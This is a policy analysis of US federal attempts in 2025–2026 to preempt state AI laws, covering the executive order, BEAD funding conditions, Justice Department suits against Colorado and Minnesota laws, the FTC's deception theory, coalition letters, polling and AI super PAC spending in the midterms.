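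States might still struggle to challenge NTIA's decisions in court. The BEAD statute exempts the agency from the usual law on such challenges and requires the court to uphold its decisions unless there was corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. Sean Conway, a former NTIA general counsel, said the agency had wide leeway and a lawsuit could prove difficult, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*. States could reply that the limits on review do not cover constitutional claims or decisions the statute never allowed.

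So far there has been little to sue over. No state is known to have lost BEAD non-deployment funds because of its AI laws. NTIA postponed its guidance on the funds in March, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (Neenan, 2026) reported that in September NTIA assigned part of the money to a new round of bids and put off a decision on other uses. States were still waiting at the end of that month, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026).

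A separate dispute shows how states might respond if NTIA applied the condition. In November, California accepted its BEAD grant but told NTIA that it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality law, which the federal terms threatened (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). Advocacy groups had urged the state to refuse the $1.4 billion. *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported two days later that the agency had not changed its position.

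#### Lawsuits against state AI laws

The attorney general created the task force on 9 January 2026, in a memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Justice Department, 2026). Trump had suggested that its lawsuits mainly argue that state laws burden interstate commerce and that existing federal regulations preempt them. Both arguments are difficult to make. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected an interstate commerce challenge to a California pork law that mostly affected farmers outside the state, and there are few federal AI regulations for a state law to conflict with.

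In its first case, the Justice Department used neither. On 9 April xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the department moved to join the lawsuit on 24 April. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The department argued that the act violated the Equal Protection Clause by making companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes by race or sex while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI for the time being, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The state then replaced the act, so no court ruled on the constitutional claim.

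The administration got much of what it wanted from Colorado, but the argument would not work against California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which require safety plans and incident reports and have nothing to do with discrimination. A free-speech claim against forced disclosure would fit those laws better, and Trump told Commerce to look for laws open to that claim. In an early test of such a claim, a federal judge refused to block California's training-data law, and xAI appealed. In July 2026 the state was asking the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

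In August the Justice Department entered a third xAI case, over a Minnesota ban on AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people. The law carries penalties of up to $500,000 and applies even if a company did not know what a user had made. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department took no position on whether the judge should block the law. The department argued that the law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry. On 4 September the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, and xAI appealed the same day. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the merits, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

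In November the Justice Department formed another AI task force, this time to coordinate its own enforcement against the misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). It is unclear how the two groups will work together.

### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC published its proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026, nearly four months late. The statement relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices. Suppose a state required a company to adjust its credit-scoring model so that approval rates differed less between racial groups. Under the FTC's theory, banks that buy the model expect the most accurate predictions, so adjusting them without telling the banks would be deceptive. The company therefore could not obey both the state law and Section 5, and federal law would prevail. The FTC described a law of this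 kind as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

The FTC acknowledged a weakness in the theory in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), conceding that a company may avoid deception by being truthful about its model's aims. The company in Jefferson could therefore comply with both laws by telling banks about the adjustment. The FTC could still argue that Jefferson's law frustrates Congress's purpose, but Congress banned deception in general and did not address how accurate software must be.

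Civil-liberties groups raised other objections. EFF (2026) and its allies argued in joint comments that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC judge which AI outputs are accurate enough. They also denied that Section 5 lets the agency displace state laws that Congress has left alone. EPIC (2026) argued that obeying a consumer-protection law does not deceive consumers. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that Colorado had already repealed the law at the center of the proposal.

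Even if a court accepted the FTC's theory, it would affect few safety laws. Jefferson's audit and incident-reporting rules do not change a model's answers, so they would not make a company deceive anyone. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as proposed and listed a court ruling on the theory or the task force's work as something to watch for.

### Force and durability compared with a statute

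Unlike a preemption statute, the executive order would give no defense to a company that ignored Jefferson's law. The FTC statement would help only slightly more. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the statement is framed as guidance rather than a rule, so a judge would have to independently find that the state law conflicts with Section 5.

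Most of these measures are also easy to undo. The next president can revoke the order on taking office, and a later commission can withdraw the statement. The broadband condition loses its power once states have spent the money. A statute, by contrast, would last until Congress changed it. A court victory on constitutional grounds would also be hard to undo. If the Supreme Court held that a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination violated equal protection, Congress could not reverse that with an ordinary law. But the ruling would cover only similar laws, and the Justice Department has not won such a ruling.

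### Effects on the case for a deal

Trump presented the order as a stopgap until Congress set a national standard, and some supporters also see it that way. The America First Policy Institute has called on Congress to write federal AI standards and to distinguish child-safety and transparency protections from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". If the order had put state laws in real danger, states might have been more willing to accept a deal that set a federal floor, to avoid losing in court.

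That danger has been modest outside Colorado. States have kept passing AI laws and enforcing older ones. A coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026, while the White House was negotiating with Congress over preemption, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). The companies therefore need a statute as much as they did in 2025, while defenders of state laws can wait. This probably gave the industry more reason to want a deal and weakened its bargaining position.

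The choice of cases may also have lost the administration some goodwill among Republicans such as Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had opposed the moratorium to protect children and performers from abuse of AI. Two months after the White House offered a trade on those subjects, the Justice Department criticized a state ban on fake nude images.

The executive measures also raise new issues for negotiators. If Congress passed a federal floor without addressing the FTC's theory, a company could still argue that Section 5 preempted a stricter state law. To rule out that argument, the bill would have to provide that neither it nor the FTC Act displaces the state laws it is meant to preserve. It could also bar agencies from withholding grants because of those laws.

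## How opponents and supporters organised

Every attempt at preemption since May 2025 has set off a campaign outside Congress. State officials of both parties, child-safety groups, labor unions and AI safety groups wrote to congressional leaders to stop preemption. Large developers, investors, trade groups and the White House pressed for it. In 2026 the two sides took the dispute into the midterm elections.

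### The case for one national rule

Congress is the only legislature that represents everyone affected by a state's rules for AI developers. A developer that sells one model nationwide will often follow the strictest large state's rule everywhere, because building a separate version for each state costs more. People in Ohio can then end up living with a rule written by California legislators, who answer only to Californians.

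Supporters also point to the cost of complying with up to fifty sets of rules. Companies can easily handle some differences. If one state requires a company to report an incident within 15 days and another within 72 hours, it can report within 72 hours in both. It would have a real problem if one state made it publish the details of its tests for biological-weapons risks and another forbade that, or if each state insisted on its own licensed auditor. Such costs would be a much heavier burden for a company with ten employees than for Google.

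Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition letter to Congress dated 28 January, called for temporary preemption of some AI-specific state laws while Congress wrote a lasting framework. The signers argued that fragmented regulation threatened national security. President Trump had made a similar argument in November 2025, writing that without one federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race", as quoted in The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025).

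The strength of the argument about China depends on the state rule. Colorado's law on automated decisions applies equally to employers using Chinese or American hiring software. California's and New York's laws on advanced models mostly require plans and reports, which should not much slow a company that spends billions on development. A state rule that delayed new models for months would do more damage, since developers in China could keep working.

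The best-known cost figures are forecasts. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's estimate that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion depends mostly on assumed growth. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, estimated that fifty different state privacy laws, rather than AI laws, could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so developers could now publish their compliance costs. The expense is probably small for the companies with the heaviest duties, which have more than $500 million in revenue. The cost argument is more persuasive against laws that also cover ordinary employers and landlords.

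### The case for leaving state laws in place

Opponents begin with the lack of federal rules. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-leaning Democrats, called state laws "the only recourse" for consumers. That goes too far, since general federal laws still apply, but Congress has passed few rules written for AI. The point about voters in Ohio is a good reason for Congress to write a national rule, but a much weaker reason to remove California's rule without replacing it.

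States have also acted sooner than Congress. The National Association of Attorneys General listed state laws against AI-generated explicit images, deceptive political messages and the use of algorithms to set rents. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, conceded on the program *Washington Watch* that some state probably had a "crazy regulation", The Washington Stand reported. But he said the states protecting children from deepfake pornography and online trafficking were mostly Republican, and he asked why his party would want to stop them.

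Many opponents also objected to the process. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for the House budget bill in May 2025 and later said she "didn't know about this clause", according to MeriTalk. She had thought she was voting on taxes, energy and border security. Seventeen Republican governors complained that Congress was "burying a provision" without a thoughtful public debate, as quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

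This objection was strong against the budget clause and even stronger against the defense clause, whose text nobody published. It was weak against the Great American AI Act, which its sponsors released as a draft for comment in June 2026. State legislators opposed that draft anyway because it would freeze their laws. EFF, a digital-rights group, had already told Congress that it would have the same concerns whether preemption came in the defense bill, a stand-alone bill or an executive order. An open debate and a separate vote would satisfy only some of the opponents.

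The two sides also disagree about whether temporary preemption would stay temporary. Supporters present it as a pause while Congress works on legislation. More than 130 organizations warned senators in June 2025 that temporary moratoria "can easily become permanent". Congress did make the internet tax ban and the preemption of some state credit reporting laws permanent after first passing them as temporary measures.

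### Who signed the letters

| Date | Signers | Position |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 40 attorneys general | Against the House moratorium |
| 3 June 2025 | 260 state legislators from 50 states | Against the House moratorium |
| 27 June 2025 | 17 Republican governors | Against the Senate's version |
| 30 June 2025 | More than 130 organizations | Against the Blackburn–Cruz text |
| 24 November 2025 | 280 state legislators from 43 states | Against a clause in the defense bill |
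| 25 November 2025 | 36 attorneys general | Against any federal moratorium |
| 28 January 2026 | Americans for Prosperity and allied groups | For temporary preemption |
| 16 June 2026 | 203 state legislators from 42 states | Against the Great American AI Act's preemption |
| 23 September 2026 | 26 attorneys general | For federal safety rules without preemption |

Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, and Liz Larson, a South Dakota Democrat, led the first letter from state legislators, according to MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. Guffey said he did not want to stifle innovation but asked whether it was "really constitutional" to take away states' right to protect their citizens, as quoted in *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) reported that Governor Sarah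 Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led the governors. They praised the rest of the budget bill and asked only for the removal of "one small portion", according to the text published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025).

The groups that signed on 30 June rarely work together. The list published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) includes Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and media, the youth-led group Encode AI, the Young People's Alliance and Americans for Responsible Innovation. It also includes the AFT teachers' union, the NAACP, the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks from AI, and conservative organizations such as the Institute for Family Studies. A month earlier, civil-rights and consumer groups had sent their own letter, NCLC's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), which stressed the use of AI in hiring, housing, health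 care and policing.

Republican support for the letters weakened. In June 2025, 130 of the 260 legislators who signed were Republicans. In November the signers were 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent, according to MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. The headline gives 290 names, but the party counts add up to 280, the number CIO Dive also reported. By then Trump had publicly demanded the clause, which may have discouraged some Republicans from signing, though the organizers also had only about a week to collect names.

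Sanders also softened her opposition. In June 2025 she said the budget bill "can't include a provision that strips states of their right to regulate AI". When Adams asked about the defense clause in December, Sanders's office praised Trump's leadership on AI and did not repeat the objection. The Washington Stand still listed her and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida among the clause's opponents that week.

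The attorneys general who signed also became a more Democratic group. Eleven Republicans who signed in November 2025, including those of Louisiana, Ohio and Tennessee, did not sign in September 2026. But the second letter asked for much more than the first, so a Republican could decline to sign it and still oppose a moratorium. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026), the signers wanted federal oversight of safety testing, government-led responses to incidents and international cooperation to pace the development of AI, as well as a ban on preemption.

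Most signers of the legislators' June 2026 letter were new. StateScoop reported that only 51 had also signed the June 2025 letter. Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) names the 2026 letter's leaders as Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican. Americans for Responsible Innovation assembled both letters, so they show that one organization could find willing legislators in most states, but are weaker evidence that a movement arose on its own.

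### Where companies and safety groups differed

Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz wanted preemption. Anthropic instead supported California's SB 53, and in February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit that opposes federal attempts to "freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards". Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quoted the company as saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines".

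In October, however, Anthropic's own draft bill would have overridden SB 53. The company could reply that it had only ever opposed preemption without adequate safeguards and that its draft included them, though safety advocates preferred the safeguards in the FRONTIER Act.

Americans for Responsible Innovation had also been open to compromise. In June 2025 its president, Brad Carson, said there was "room for a debate" on preempting a targeted set of state laws if Congress passed a federal framework. This put him closer to the sponsors of the 2026 bills than to EFF, although he rejected the sponsors' first draft. An article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu says the two political networks built with AI money also share some ground. It says both accept some rules and agree on protecting children, and that they are not complete opposites even on preemption.

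### Tactics from one bill to the next

Opponents of the budget clause used the Byrd rule to narrow it and an amendment to strike it. The letters of late June 2025 supported these efforts in the Senate, because a Republican senator who voted against the clause could point to a Republican governor who wanted it removed.

There was no vote on the clause in the defense bill, so opponents had to reach the negotiators before they finalised the text. Quinlan reported that on 17 November 2025 Majority Leader Steve Scalise said House leaders were circulating language, and that Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called it "a poison pill" the same day. The California Attorney General (2025) wrote to the leaders of both chambers on 21 November, and the letters from 280 legislators and 36 attorneys general followed within four days. The association of state chief information officers also objected.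 Scalise abandoned the attempt on 2 December, fifteen days after he had said the language was circulating.

Members of the Progressive Caucus voted by a supermajority to oppose any preemption language in the defense bill. This threat was weaker than it sounds because many of them usually vote against the defense bill anyway, so adding a preemption clause would not lose their votes. The members who mattered were those who would vote for the bill only if it left out the clause, and most of those were probably more moderate.

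Demands for a separate vote were awkward for supporters. Trump had urged Congress to put preemption in the defense bill "or pass a separate Bill", but a separate bill would have needed at least seven Democratic votes in the Senate, and supporters were unlikely to get those for a plain moratorium.

Opponents also proposed their own legislation. Senator Edward Markey's bill and Representative Maxine Waters's amendment would have cut off money for federal action against state AI laws. Several Republicans had fought the moratorium, but none cosponsored Markey's bill when he introduced it, probably because that meant opposing an order the president had just signed. In September 2025, Hawley joined Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, on a different kind of counter-bill, which would require developers to put advanced AI systems through an Energy Department testing program. Neither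 bill had become law by early December 2026.

After December 2025 the campaign also extended to federal agencies. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Some safety advocates backed riders they liked. The Alliance for Secure AI criticized preemption in the Great American AI Act, but its leader spoke hopefully about the chip-export controls that members wanted to add to the fiscal 2027 defense bill. The chip controls did have public texts, and they are much more closely connected to national security than a ban on state hiring rules is. But a critic could fairly call this inconsistent, because someone who believes that Congress should vote separately on every major policy would have to object to both.

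### What the polls measured

In November 2025 the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) published a letter against preemption that cited a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology-policy group. The survey found that 80 percent of US adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, including 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans. Respondents chose between keeping such rules even if AI developed more slowly and developing AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules. Gallup did not ask whether Congress or the states should write the rules, so someone who wanted one strict federal law to replace all state laws could have given the same answer as someone who wanted to protect California's laws.

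An NBC News poll in March 2026 found that 57 percent of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also reported a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, which found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39.

By November voters seemed to care more. Hendrix (2026) reported in *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* that 56 percent of respondents in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the poll asked about one subject directly, which usually produces higher numbers than a ranking of 39. It also combined AI with data centers, which many people oppose because of electricity bills, noise or land use. Voters with those objections may have no opinion on who should regulate AI models.

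### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections without coordinating with candidates, did most of the spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that one of the industry's aims was to punish lawmakers who pushed state AI rules.

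Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic has given millions of dollars to the network's associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not go to elections. This condition has limited effect because the gift can free other donations for campaigning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave the network $1 million.

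Estimates of the money vary with what they include. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). In June, the research group OpenSecrets counted just over $75 million in federal filings. By Election Day, AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker that Stan cites. Chenoweth's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026) found in August that they had also put money into state races.

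More than a quarter of the federal total was spent on one Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who had helped write New York's RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Sledge counted $21.3 million spent for and against him by the two networks, out of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Stan's figures are slightly higher, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him.

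Bores lost in June, but Public First had outspent its rival by nearly two to one, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that an advocate on Bores's side said Leading the Future had not celebrated, which he took as a sign that it knew it was not responsible for the defeat.

Leading the Future's other spending is even weaker evidence of what voters think of preemption. One of its affiliates spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a Republican running for a House seat in Texas. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the ad promoted him as a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI. Gober won the nomination. In the general election, the network spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats that the favored candidate would nearly always have won anyway. As of late October, only 5 percent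 of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that tracks campaign money, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centers and AI.

Among competitive races in November, the network spent the most, $4.8 million, supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races also lost, but 2026 was a bad year for Republicans everywhere. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

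### Evidence that the campaigns changed outcomes

Senator Maria Cantwell and her staff had the best-documented success. After they objected to the broadband condition, the Senate parliamentarian limited it to the new $500 million, which left states with much less reason to drop their AI laws.

The governors' letter is harder to credit with changing votes. Six Republican senators were known to oppose the clause before the vote to strike it. Three of them, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Hawley of Missouri and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, came from the 17 states whose governors had signed. Known opponents made up about 9 percent of the 32 Republican senators from those states, compared with about 14 percent (three of 21) in the other states. Some of the other states had Democratic governors who could not have joined a Republican letter, and other senators may have changed their minds quietly. Still,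 these figures give no sign that a governor's signature influenced the state's senators.

The letter from 130 organizations reached the Senate on the day Blackburn abandoned her compromise, and it contained the same objection to the burden test that lawyers were raising. The pressure probably helped change Blackburn's mind. But five other Republicans already opposed the clause, enough to remove it without her if they all voted against it, so the campaign may have affected the 99 to 1 margin more than the outcome.

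Divisions among Republicans are an obvious alternative explanation for the clause's failure in the defense bill. Adams quotes Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, as saying that the clause had "lost its momentum" and lacked support. Rogers and the other negotiators also had their own reasons to keep a disputed subject out of the bill, and they needed Democratic votes in the Senate. No negotiator is known to have said that a letter changed their mind.

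The two explanations overlap, however. The 103 Republican legislators and the Republican attorneys general who wrote in November were part of the division. Louisiana's attorney general was among them, and both Scalise and House Speaker Mike Johnson represent Louisiana. A letter like that can show leaders that a party split extends to their own states, though it cannot create the split. It probably made an already difficult clause look politically riskier.

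Campaign money explains little of what happened in 2025. Leading the Future did not exist when the Senate voted in July. By November it had its $100 million and the president shared its position, yet the clause failed again. A slow Congress favors opponents of preemption, because state laws stay in force until Congress acts. Fortune suggested after the Manhattan primary that a slow Congress favors Leading the Future, which may be true of federal regulation in general.

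If the money was meant to frighten state legislators, it had mixed results. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who signed the 130 organizations' letter of June 2025, defied White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill. He attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state senate and won. *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (Marwick, 2026) reports that Manny Rutinel, who cosponsored Colorado's 2024 AI Act, took a US House seat from the Republicans in November. Bores, the best-known counterexample, lost, but his defeat is difficult to blame on his AI law. Other legislators may still have quietly avoided the subject.

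The November elections will affect preemption more than any letter did, but the AI campaigns were only a small part of the reason Democrats won. Marwick also lists the cost of living, Trump's unpopularity, tariffs and the war with Iran among the reasons. Londono, a supporter of light regulation writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that the threat of a veto could push the new Congress toward a modest bill that deals with the main concerns about AI. But some of the members who would negotiate that bill ran on stricter rules, including Michigan's new senator, Abdul El-Sayed, who campaigned for a federal agency to regulate the most advanced models.
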